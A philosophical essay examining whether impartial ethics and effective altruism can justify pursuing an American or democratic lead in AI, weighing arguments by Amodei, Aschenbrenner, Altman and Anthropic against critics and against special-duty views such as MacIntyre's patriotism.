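# Impartial Ethics and the Pursuit of National or Democratic Advantage in AI

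## Impartial ethics, national advantage and what it would take to reconcile them

In an impartial ethic, equal interests count equally, whoever has them. Nationality does not matter in itself, so a death or a cure matters as much in Lagos or Chengdu as in Chicago. People who pursue national or democratic advantage in artificial intelligence (AI) want one country, or a group of allied countries, to have more capable AI than its rivals and stay ahead of them. Some people hold both commitments, including some who come out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They appear to contradict themselves, because pursuing this advantage favours particular countries.

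The policy has powerful backers in the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes more recent statements of support. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 in favour of steps that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and President Trump insisted that the country was leading China and would stay ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic give a broader reason. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), both have said that a more democratic world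 depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. Zuckerberg's reason, as stated, concerns only Americans, whereas an impartial person could at least consider the one Altman and Amodei give.

### Equal welfare and equal standing

The term "impartial ethics" is used for two views that can lead to different conclusions about the same policy. Impartial welfare maximisation is the view that we should bring about the most well-being overall, giving equal weight to equal interests whoever has them. Moral cosmopolitanism is the view that every person has equal moral standing regardless of nationality. *Cosmopolitan Impartiality and Patriotic Partiality* defines it as treating individuals as the ultimate units of moral worth. Countries then matter only because of the people in them, so we can't judge whether a loss for "China" is good or bad without knowing how it affects Chinese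 people and everyone else.

A person can be a moral cosmopolitan without adding up everyone's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002) traces the view to several sources. Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, appealed to the "common and equal utility of all nations". Immanuel Kant held that all rational beings belong to a single moral community as free and equal members, which is a claim about moral standing rather than total welfare.

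Suppose a coalition with superior AI took over the government of a poor country and ran it well, so that incomes rose and fewer children died, while the inhabitants lost all say in how they lived. A welfare maximiser would weigh the gains against the losses and might approve. A cosmopolitan who starts from rights or equal standing could object regardless of how the gains and losses compare, because the inhabitants would be dominated, meaning subject to another's power without any effective say over how it is used.

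Cosmopolitans can be more permissive in other respects. Strict cosmopolitans, in the encyclopedia's terms, deny that the duty to give aid is stronger when the needy person is a compatriot. Moderate cosmopolitans accept duties to people everywhere but add special duties to fellow citizens. Cottingham (1998) similarly says in *Impartiality* that the Kantian tradition, which grounds impartiality in fairness and respect, tends to leave open how much partiality it permits. A moderate cosmopolitan can therefore favour her own country somewhat for its own sake, while a welfare maximiser could favour hers only on other grounds.

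In the philosopher Bernard Gert's analysis, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on impartiality, calling someone impartial also requires specifying towards whom and in what respect. A mother may be impartial among her five children in the care she gives them, whether or not she is impartial among job applicants. A government could likewise be impartial about health, offering AI-designed medicines to the whole world on equal terms, and still favor itself in power by keeping all the military uses of AI.

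### How effective altruism defines itself

Effective altruism is close to impartial welfare maximisation but not identical to it. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the people who coined the name in 2011, led the drafting of the definition that the Centre for Effective Altruism uses. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) describes one project of using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to maximise the good with a given unit of resources, and another of using the findings to try to improve the world. He tentatively understands "the good" in impartial and welfarist terms, so that doing good means promoting well-being and everyone's well-being counts equally.

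MacAskill also gives a precise version of the principle. Two possible worlds containing the same finite set of people are equally good if each person in the first can be paired with a different person in the second who is exactly as well off. On this principle, if a thousand Americans and a thousand Chinese people swapped levels of well-being, one for one, the world would be neither better nor worse. MacAskill notes that the definition excludes views on which the well-being of one's co-nationals counts for more than that of foreigners. It is compatible with utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their total well-being, and with views that value equality or give priority to the worse off.

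MacAskill includes the word "tentatively" because he treats welfarism as a working assumption that the movement would revise if it came to think otherwise. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 52.5 per cent wanted welfarism and impartiality in the definition and 25 per cent did not. He defines effective altruism as a project, not a set of duties, so it makes no claim about how much anyone must sacrifice. Someone who gives a tenth of her income to anti-malaria charities and votes for American supremacy out of patriotism has broken no rule of effective altruism. She needs an argument that counts foreigners in full only if she presents American supremacy as a way of doing the most good. MacAskill also keeps the project within side constraints, which are moral limits such as other people's rights, so showing that a policy did the most good would not be enough if it violated those rights.

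In *Cosmopolitanism*, a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, Hallquist (2014) argued that effective altruists take cosmopolitanism, their commitment to foreigners, too much for granted. As far as he could tell, members supported it unanimously but seldom discussed it. When they did, they called it "impartiality", which he found too vague because judges and journalists are also impartial within their own domains. He thought most people outside the movement did not share the view, and could hardly imagine a politician defending free trade because it would hurt their own country a little but help foreigners enormously. The post is one member's impression from twelve years ago and cannot show what members think about AI policy now.

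An exchange under the post is relevant to AI, though it was not about AI. A commenter asked whether a cosmopolitan could reject immigration reform if the goal was to benefit all people, and Hallquist agreed that in theory cosmopolitans might disagree about it. People who give everyone's interests equal weight can also disagree about keeping one country ahead in AI, because the right policy depends on many disputed facts. Hallquist did recommend a check on such reasoning, which he took from the philosopher Richard Chappell. It is to ask someone who calls civilian casualties in a war proportionate whether they would still seem so if the dead had a different nationality. Similarly, one can ask an American who supports keeping the United States ahead in AI whether the burdens on outsiders would seem justified if Americans were the outsiders.

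Hallquist left animals and future generations out of his definition, but many arguments about AI do consider the future. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. For a longtermist, the stakes of an AI contest include the possibility of lock-in, a state of affairs in which values or a distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time. That possibility is a reason to stop an authoritarian state from entrenching its rule, and an equally good reason to worry about any other winner with the power to do so.

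### Good for the nation, the bloc or the world

A lead is the time by which one side's most capable AI is ahead of its rivals'. Supporters of an American lead make different claims about who gains from it, often within a few lines of each other. Some claims are about the nation. In July 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that the United States must win the race "to remain the leading economic and military power", in remarks reproduced by the law firm Katten. Other claims are about the democratic bloc, meaning the United States and allied democracies treated as one side. The officials who introduced the government's AI plan that month, quoted in The Hill, wrote of "global dominance" and then of a race that "the United States and its allies" had to win. The White House web page for the plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, describes turning the American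 lead into "an enduring global alliance" while keeping adversaries from free-riding.

The remaining claim is that a lead in AI would be good for the world, including outsiders and the citizens of adversaries. Altman and Amodei make this claim when they speak of a more democratic world. It also underlies Amodei's entente strategy, a 2024 proposal that a coalition of democracies gain an AI advantage, use it for military superiority, and offer the benefits to countries that join.

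Each claim could be true while the others are false. An American lead might enrich Americans and leave allies dependent on a supplier that dictates terms. A lead for the whole bloc might make its members safe and prosperous while most of humanity, living outside the bloc, had to accept whatever it decided. Moving from "good for the United States" to "good for the world" requires further premises, for instance that the winner would share the gains, that it would not abuse its power, and that the effort to win would not cause a disaster.

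Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use "AGI Racing" for the view that some actor, usually the US government, should make reaching AGI faster than others the main goal of its actions on frontier AI. In their reconstruction, this view assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it while competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough technological and other superiority to dominate every other actor in the world), that the nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or is likely to.

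This is an argument from national self-interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that someone with a cosmopolitan morality who argues that a country *morally* should race needs to show that its victory would be much better for the world. They suggest that someone might defend this claim by arguing that liberal democracies might be substantially less likely to put a decisive advantage to nefarious use, either because they would mostly leave other states alone or because they would spread liberal democracy. A slightly better winner would not justify racing if racing made a catastrophe for everyone more likely.

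They devote their paper to the self-interested version because they consider it less demanding, and say that the same arguments also undermine the moral one. That seems right about the harms. A disaster that kills the racing country's citizens would probably kill others too, and an impartial observer counts all of them. But counting everyone also increases the possible benefits. If a democratic victory spared billions of foreigners from tyranny, a government that considered only its own citizens would leave out most of that benefit. So the moral case for racing could in principle hold even if the self-interested one fails, and it needs to be examined separately.

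*The Selfish Moratorium* (2026) argues that under some conditions states would serve their own interests by halting rather than racing, without making any moral concession. In those conditions, a nationalist and a cosmopolitan would support the same treaty for different reasons, but they might disagree once one country saw a way to benefit from breaking it.

### Instrumental and basic partiality

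Suppose a mother spends the evening teaching her own child to read, although a child down the street needs the help more. One justification is that all children may be better off when each has particular adults who know them and take responsibility for them than when everyone intervenes in every child's upbringing. The other is that she has reason to favour her child simply because he is hers.

The same distinction applies to countries. Instrumental partiality means favouring one country or bloc because one expects that to be best for everyone. Basic partiality means favouring one's own country because it is one's own, even where that is not best for everyone. Some philosophers defend basic partiality as a duty to compatriots. Impartial welfare maximisation permits instrumental partiality but rules out basic partiality. *The Special Obligations Objection*, an article on utilitarianism and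 special ties, cites the philosopher Robert Goodin's suggestion that special obligations are general duties distributed among particular people. On that account, if some children, such as orphans or refugees, have no one to care for them, everyone else must seek a remedy. And if a parent could save either her own child or five others, the right act is to save the five, even though the love that would stop her is good to have.

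The mother would act the same way under either justification on an ordinary evening, and the difference would show only in hard cases. The same is true with AI. Two Americans may both want their country to lead. If good evidence appeared that a jointly controlled project would serve the world better, the one whose partiality is instrumental would have to change her mind, while the one whose partiality is basic would not. Instrumental partiality also implies, odd as it sounds, that if an American lead is best for everyone, an impartial citizen of China with the same evidence should want it too. An argument that could persuade only people on the winning side is probably not impartial.

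The Stoics, who first gave cosmopolitanism practical content, accepted something like instrumental partiality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought that nobody can serve all human beings equally well, so a person may help some far more than others if that is the best he can do for human beings as such. The encyclopedia also notes that empire made cosmopolitanism very easy for many Romans to accept, because they could identify Rome with the city of all mankind. Their example is a reason for caution when people conclude that the good of the world coincides with the supremacy of their own country.

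Partiality can also be self-defeating. *The Special Obligations Objection* takes a case from Derek Parfit in which two parents must each choose, without communicating, between a slight benefit for their own child and a greater benefit for the other's. Whatever the other does, each parent does better for their own child by choosing the slight benefit, so both children end up with less than if both parents had chosen the greater one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find the same structure, a prisoner's dilemma, in how advocates of racing describe the contest between states. On their account, each state gains by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that account of the payoffs. But for anyone who accepts it, an impartial aim gives a motive to look for a way out, since the people on the other side are among those one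 is trying to protect.

### Leading, racing, denying chips and military superiority

"Winning" can refer to several policies, and a person can support one without supporting the others. A country can keep a lead through better research and more investment without slowing anybody down. Racing means putting speed ahead of other aims, including safety, in order to reach advanced AI first. A country with a comfortable lead could choose not to race and use part of that lead for testing, while a country that is behind might race hard.

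Governments can try to slow rival AI developers by denying them compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models. One means is export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or other technology to particular countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing competitors as one of the two priorities that follow from the racing view, the other being a refusal to accept rules that would slow oneself. But a government can try to lead without denying its rivals powerful chips. In December 2025 President Trump, whose administration was set on leading, announced that Nvidia could export its powerful H200 processors to China, subject to a 25 per cent fee on sales. Babic and Wong (2026), two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong who consider "AI race" a misnomer, describe the outcry in Washington, where Senator Elizabeth Warren was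 among those who accused him of "selling out". A government could also restrict chip exports to buy time for safety work while refusing to hurry its own laboratories.

Better AI models do not by themselves give a country military superiority, and a decisive strategic advantage is even harder to achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such an advantage may require a gap of many levels of capability, which espionage or sabotage could close before anyone exploited it. A person could therefore want democracies to stay far enough ahead that nobody can coerce them and still oppose any attempt to use that lead to control everyone else.

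### The impartial test

For each of these policies, an impartial agent may back a side only if doing so has better expected results for everyone than the available alternatives, including cooperation.

"Expected" means that possible outcomes count in proportion to their likelihood, so a small chance of an enormous disaster can outweigh a probable modest gain. "For everyone" refers to all people taken together, so a policy can qualify even if some people don't end up better off. A moral cosmopolitan who starts from rights will therefore want to add the condition that the policy must not deny anyone equal standing in the process.

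Supporters of a lead most easily skip the comparison with alternatives. Showing that an American victory would be better than a Chinese one does not meet the test, because those are seldom the only two possibilities. Countries could agree on mandatory safety testing and ways to verify it, or jointly refrain from building the most dangerous systems. Several countries could develop advanced AI in a project they control jointly. A single country could also put more effort into safety at home without waiting for a treaty, as Rendall and colleagues urge the United States to do.

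Some of these options may not be available. Mutual restraint, for example, would be impossible if a rival were certain to race whatever anyone else did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do in that case, which they think is unrealistic because a country that races gives its rivals a reason to race too. If they are right, a government's own policy helps cause the lack of cooperation, so the government cannot treat it as fixed.

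## The impartial case for a democratic lead in AI

Most people who argue for a democratic lead do treat the lack of cooperation as more or less fixed. They expect extremely capable AI within years, doubt that Washington and Beijing will agree to hold back, and fear what an autocracy would do with the technology if it got there first. None of them presents the case as a formal argument, but one can piece it together from what their essays have in common:

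1. Powerful AI will soon be the main source of military and economic power.
2. Autocratic governments could use it for repression that their subjects could never reverse, and could extend that repression to other countries.
3. Development will not stop, and some side will lead it.
4. A leading group of democracies would treat outsiders better than a leading autocracy would.
5. A large lead would give the leaders time to make AI safe.
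6. The leaders could later share the benefits with everyone.

The impartial argument is that it would be best for everyone if democracies gained and kept a large lead in AI, even if that meant denying chips to rivals and building superior armed forces.

None of the six premises refers to the interests of Americans. Someone in Chengdu could accept them all, so this is an argument for instrumental partiality rather than patriotism. But the essays also give a different kind of reason, which that person would have no cause to share.

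### The stick and the carrot

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, is mostly about the good that AI could do. By "powerful AI" he means systems that are smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He starts from everyone's welfare, and would call it a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the rich world but did little for the rest. Income per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. His dream scenario is growth of 20 per cent a year in developing countries. He writes of the dignity and equality that we owe "to every human being on earth", and mentions that he was an early donor to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many effective altruists rely on.

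Amodei does not expect freedom to spread as readily as medicine, because he sees no strong reason why AI would favour democracy and peace. He also thinks it will improve propaganda and surveillance, two of an autocrat's main tools. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that authoritarian states cannot overpower them and so that they can prevent human rights abuses inside those states. The first aim serves the democracies' own safety, but the second would help outsiders, especially the citizens of the authoritarian states.

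Amodei proposes an entente strategy, a name also used by a then forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use the resulting advantage to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. As the carrot, it would offer a share in the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As the coalition grew, its worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain as everyone else.

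If all this worked, the result might be what Amodei calls an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, around the time the political scientist Francis Fukuyama was writing about a final triumph of liberal democracy, and Amodei imagines that moment lasting. He also expects people in autocracies to benefit before their governments give in, because democracies with better AI could open information channels that no censor could block. A dissident might carry an AI adviser with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia.

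In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reports that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He considers it fundamentally flawed regardless of one's ethical preferences.

Offering AI's benefits on the condition that governments join the coalition also raises a difficulty for an impartial reader. If we owe equality to every human being, a sick child has the same claim on an AI-designed medicine whether or not her government has joined. Amodei could reply that conditions bring governments in sooner, so more children eventually get the medicine. But that prediction about governments may be wrong, and in the meantime the coalition would be withholding treatment from people who had no say in the matter.

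Amodei later took a more generous line in a footnote to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 post. He wrote that everyone should be able to benefit from AI, including people in China and other authoritarian countries, and that the goal was to keep those countries from military dominance. Soon afterwards, Jordan Schneider interviewed him for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. Schneider pointed out that a sixth of humanity lives in China and asked how export controls fit with AI that helps people flourish. Amodei answered that both belonged to a single worldview. A company can keep a powerful model on its own computers and rent out access to it, so Chinese users could have it design cancer drugs or improve energy production while the company blocked requests about hydrogen bombs or the location of nuclear submarines. In the long run, he wanted everyone to have all the uses of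 AI, under some form of international governance that the United States would negotiate from a position of strength.

He also told Schneider that his view would be "completely different" if China had liberalised, because his concern was its form of government, as one would expect if his partiality is instrumental.

Anthropic's practice has since become more restrictive than this picture of trade. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that in September 2025 the company had closed its models to businesses anywhere in the world whose majority owners are headquartered in restricted regions such as China. He also said that AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first". That responsibility follows from equal concern for everyone only if American security is also what the rest of the world most needs.

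### Why a balance of power would not be enough

Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies in AI, not just keep up with them. He explains why in the DeepSeek post, which he wrote after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had come close to the performance of American models at lower cost. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. If China got those chips, the world would be bipolar, with both the United States and China having such AI. He doubted that this would stay balanced, because China could direct more of its talent and capital to military uses and already had a large industrial base. If China did not get the chips, the world would be unipolar, at least for a time, with only the United States and its allies having such AI. Because AI can help to build better AI, they might turn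 a temporary lead into a lasting one.

Amodei says his post focuses on export controls and US national security. Two of his reasons matter to people outside the United States. He expects the Chinese government's human rights violations and its aggressive behaviour abroad to get worse if China matches the United States in AI.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei gave another reason for wanting a lead, one that does not depend on which country is worse. If two rivals are level, each has every incentive to keep pushing, and neither can stop to check its work without falling behind. If the United States were two years ahead, he suggested, it might spend six months of that making its systems safe and still be in front. Export controls appeal to him because they widen the gap without requiring American companies to go faster. One country can put all its companies under the same safety law, but he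 sees nothing comparable between the United States and China, which face each other in "Hobbesian international anarchy", with no authority above them to enforce a rule. He thought agreements might make things 10 per cent safer, and that only compelling evidence of danger to both countries could make them much safer than that.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes more fully the repression he fears. Autocrats today depend on people to carry out their orders, and powerful AI could remove the limit this sets on them, which is that people sometimes refuse. He describes swarms of armed drones that follow every citizen, systems that read all the world's electronic communications and list the disloyal, AI companions that shape a person's opinions over years, and a "virtual Bismarck" that plans strategy for whoever controls it. He writes that the Chinese people are the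 most likely to suffer, and that they have no voice in what their government does. He argues that a balance of power wouldn't help them, because even if no country could conquer the others, the world might divide into autocratic spheres, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each holding down a population without powerful AI of its own.

Amodei then ranks the actors he worries about by their access to AI, their political power and their history of repression. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, which rank ahead of non-democratic countries with large data centres and of AI companies, including his own. Although he advocates democratic leadership, his criteria put democracies second because most autocracies cannot build frontier AI and the United States can. He calls democracies the immune system that the world needs to fight autocracies,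 and adds that an immune system can turn on its host. AI tools take so few people to operate that a government could get around the safeguards that keep its army and intelligence services from acting against its own population, and some of those safeguards are already eroding.

His claim that democracies would lead better therefore holds only if they draw a hard line against mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". These limits most directly protect the democracies' own citizens. For everyone else, he proposes an international taboo under which the worst uses of powerful AI might count as crimes against humanity.

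He also takes it for granted that someone will lead, because he argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't follow it, others soon will. If every company in the democracies stopped, he argues, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce a halt or persuade those countries to accept one. He thinks only a moderate slowdown is realistic, in which chip controls hold autocracies back for a few years and the democracies use that time to build more carefully.

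### A coalition that everyone might join

By June 2026 the proposal for an entente had developed into a list of terms for its members. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei restates the premise about power in its strongest form. A country with a hundred million AI geniuses, he writes, could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone production and intelligence. A nation only three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

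He lists six principles for the coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, spread the economic benefits of AI, and defend each other with AI and against it. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. If AI destroyed jobs, they would cooperate on economic policy. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs.

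The common rules on risk would protect everybody if they prevented an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI. The ban on repression protects anyone living under a member government. Mutual defence and economic cooperation are only for members. The benefits also flow mainly within the coalition, though Amodei hopes coordination could help bring them to developing countries.

The terms of entry have changed since the 2024 essay, in which countries received the benefits in exchange for supporting a strategy to promote democracy. In the later essay, the coalition starts with like-minded democracies and gradually admits countries that are less naturally aligned but willing to meet its standards. Ideally, Amodei writes, the whole world would join. This matters from an impartial standpoint because a coalition that included everyone would no longer favour some people over others. Until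 then, the members would try to make it "less and less attractive" to be outside. If some regimes never join, Amodei's fallback is that the democracies will be in the best position to contain and outcompete them. The people living under those regimes would then be harmed by exclusion without ever receiving what was supposed to justify it.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, estimates that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones at the time, and argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and instead describes a continuing contest on four fronts: which countries build the most capable models, which put AI to use most effectively at home, whose chips and models the world economy runs on, and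 which stay politically stable through the economic upheaval. *2028* treats model capability as the most important front, but warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply.

In the first scenario, Congress and the administration close the loopholes in chip controls and deter "distillation attacks", in which Chinese companies use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. By 2028 the American lead is 12 to 24 months and growing, so China can't match an American company's latest leap until 2029 or 2030. The global economy relies mainly on American AI. The lead attracts new partners to the coalition, which strengthens the lead further. The United States also gains leverage to get Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

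In the second scenario, policymakers leave the loopholes open or relax the controls. In Anthropic's introduction, Chinese firms catch up and even pull ahead. In the milder, more detailed version, Chinese models are a few months behind, but China uses them more effectively in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers also gain footholds in infrastructure around the world, and its cheap models and data centres spread through poorer countries. Neither scenario includes the two governments agreeing on limits while they are roughly level. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

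Anthropic gives both impartial and national reasons for a democratic lead. Its mission is for humanity to get through the transition to powerful AI safely, and it argues that if repressive regimes lead AI development, things will probably go worse for their own citizens as well as for others. It also says that a lead protects the national security of the United States and other democracies, and it worries about Chinese access to critical American infrastructure. Its safety argument is universal in form. Anthropic expects companies in a close race to release models too early, and it thinks Chinese laboratories are less careful than American ones, noting that only 3 of the top 13 Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

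Anthropic counts the spread of cheap Chinese AI in the global South as a loss, because it gives the CCP influence over those markets. An impartial reader would have to weigh that influence against what the customers gain. A clinic in a poor country may be better off with a second-rate model if it can't afford a first-rate one. And if Chinese companies stopped competing outside a few autocracies, as they do in Anthropic's first scenario, American suppliers would have less reason to keep prices low. The case for a democratic lead could still hold if the danger from the CCP is large enough, or if American companies make AI cheap for the poor anyway. But Anthropic's scenarios don't settle the question, because Anthropic judges success in them by which side leads.

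### Survival, pluralism and "no third option"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a starker version of the case in June 2024, before Amodei's essays on the subject. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humans, would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and could even allow the leader to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used.

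Aschenbrenner often argues from the interests of the democratic bloc. He writes that the survival of the free world is at stake, that peace and freedom depend on American preeminence, and that "the United States must win". But he also gives a reason that an impartial person could share without thinking American values superior. He says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are. Free societies can experiment, argue and correct their mistakes, whereas a dictator with a perfectly obedient robot police force could impose one doctrine for ever, with no risk of a coup or an uprising. The same concern applies to a democratic winner, and Aschenbrenner admits that anyone who held such power would find it hard to resist using it. He hopes that the winner would follow the framers of the American constitution and let radically different values flourish.

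Aschenbrenner's safety argument is close to Amodei's. A two-year lead, unlike a two-month one, would leave room to slow down for six months at a critical moment or to move computing power into safety research. He calls the hope for a safety treaty fanciful, because each side could gain so much by breaking it. He argues that the United States should instead use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear weapons, when it offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for non-proliferation. Amodei's 2026 coalition would let its members keep their sovereignty, and he hopes that others will join. Aschenbrenner relies more openly on American power, so outsiders would have to trust the United States more under his version.

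Sam Altman put less weight on military victory and more on access to AI's benefits. In a July 2024 Washington Post article, he called for a coalition led by the United States. Ma's *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024) reports that he offered a choice between a global AI that spreads its benefits and an authoritarian one that entrenches its rulers, and wrote that "there is no third option". He appealed explicitly to everyone's welfare. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) quotes him as wanting a future "built to benefit the most people possible", and as predicting that authoritarian regimes would keep the scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves. He asked for better security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and global institutions that might resemble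 the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first two would also help his own company, though they could still be good policy. But he defended building data centres and power plants by appealing to the national interest, arguing that early broadband networks kept the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades. An impartial case would need separate reasons to think that more American data centres would benefit people in other countries.

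People in the policy world have reached similar conclusions. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urges the United States to work with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. The paper is not wholly independent of Amodei, who thanks two of its authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, for comments on his 2026 policy essay. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, has published a proposal called "Chips for Peace" that puts more emphasis on how to use the lead. It calls for the United States and its allies to build rules and institutions that protect against extreme risks while spreading prosperity.

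### What an impartial reader has to accept

An impartial reader can accept the case for a democratic lead without accepting every premise on the list. The claims about repression, safety and sharing (2, 5 and 6) describe the benefits of such a lead, and one large benefit might be enough. Someone who doubted that the leaders would share much could still support them because tyranny would be worse. The case depends more on the claims about power and about the certainty of a leader (1 and 3). If AI turns out to be one important technology among many, or if rivals can agree to hold back, there is much less reason to accept the downsides of a contest.

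The claim that some side will lead assumes there will be no joint project, verified agreement, or lasting balance of power. Amodei and Aschenbrenner give reasons against treaties, and Amodei also gives reasons against relying on a balance. Those reasons are weaker if, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, one country's racing gives its rivals a reason to race.

The premise about repression covers both the conquest of other countries and the oppression of people an autocracy already rules. A democratic lead could prevent the conquest, but it would not free the autocracy's own subjects. A government that is 18 months behind gets its surveillance system 18 months late, and after that the delay no longer helps the people it rules. To help them further, the coalition would have to use those months to change how the regime behaves, whether through Amodei's bargain, uncensored information or outside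 pressure. Because more than a billion people live in China, changing the regime's behavior matters greatly in an impartial count of everyone's welfare, though it hardly affects a calculation about American security.

The claim that democracies would treat outsiders better is plausible only if what restrains democratic governments at home also restrains them abroad. Courts and elections protect citizens, but outsiders have no vote. The habits and values of free societies might still carry over to how they treat outsiders, or a coalition of democracies might check its strongest member. The claim must also hold for whoever would actually control the technology, which might be an American president or the head of a company.

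The argument from safety applies whether or not the leader is a democracy. Two laboratories with similar capabilities will be tempted to neglect safety whatever their governments are like, so a reader who thought neither side much better than the other could still want one of them to be far ahead. The United States would be the obvious candidate because it is already ahead, but the same reasoning would favour China if China were ahead and equally careful. The argument also assumes that the leaders would use their lead for safety. Each month they delay for safety work shortens the lead by a month, and a government that believes its survival depends on the lead may never feel able to give any of it up. There is a similar doubt about whether the leaders would share the benefits of AI, even if they could.

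Even if we grant all six premises, the conclusion needs a seventh, that the effort to gain the lead would not do everyone more harm than the lead would do them good. Amodei partly addresses this when he admits that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of autocracies, and proposes chip controls to ease that tension. How well the controls would do so depends on how China responds. A critic in the newsletter Nonzero accepts that Amodei's concern about authoritarianism is sincere, but thinks his strategy makes it more likely that China would bomb American data centres or invade Taiwan, and that a nuclear war would follow.

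## The case from special duties to one's own country

Even if the impartial case for a democratic lead in AI fails, a case based on special duties might succeed. Many people think that a government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners, so it may, or even must, put them first in AI even if the world as a whole is no better off. Defenders of this view, called basic partiality, disagree about where the extra duty comes from, and their answers have different implications for what a country may do to outsiders.

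Suppose a rich state pays for AI that reads scans and plans treatments in its own public hospitals. A poorer country has saved enough to buy chips to do the same, but the rich state blocks the sale to stay ahead in medical AI. Most people would let the state pay for its own hospitals first, but blocking the sale is much harder to defend.

### Patriotism

In *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* (1984), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre distinguishes patriotism from support for a country as the champion of some ideal. In the First World War, he notes, Max Weber backed Germany for the sake of *Kultur* and Émile Durkheim backed France for the sake of civilisation. People of any nationality could have backed either country for the same reason, but only the French can be patriotic about France. By this standard, Amodei's main argument is not patriotic, because an American patriot would want America to lead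 even if China had liberalised.

MacIntyre bases the case for patriotism on three premises. People learn morality only in the form that some particular community gives it. Moral rules are justified by goods that people enjoy in the shared life of a particular community. And people stay moral largely because others in their community hold them to it. If these premises are true, someone who lost her community would be likely to lose her morality too, so she could not treat loyalty to her community as merely a personal preference that morality permits.

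Liberals usually answer that patriotism is fine within impartial limits. MacIntyre reports the patriot's reply that such patriotism is empty when it matters most. When two communities need the same scarce resource, such as farmland or fossil fuel, impartial morality counts everyone equally, while patriotism requires each side to pursue its own community's interests. Advanced chips can be scarce in the same way. A patriot of this kind would fund the hospitals at home, and would stop the sale if the country's survival, or perhaps even just its large interests, depended on it.

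MacIntyre leaves open whether the three premises are true, and he concedes that patriotism is "a permanent source of moral danger", because a patriot may have to support an enterprise that is bad for humanity. His example is Adam von Trott, who plotted against Hitler from inside Germany to save the German nation, and unavoidably strengthened the Nazi cause in doing so. But MacIntyre thinks impartial morality is dangerous too, because it leaves social ties too open to criticism and because a country could not defend itself with soldiers who judged each war from a neutral standpoint.

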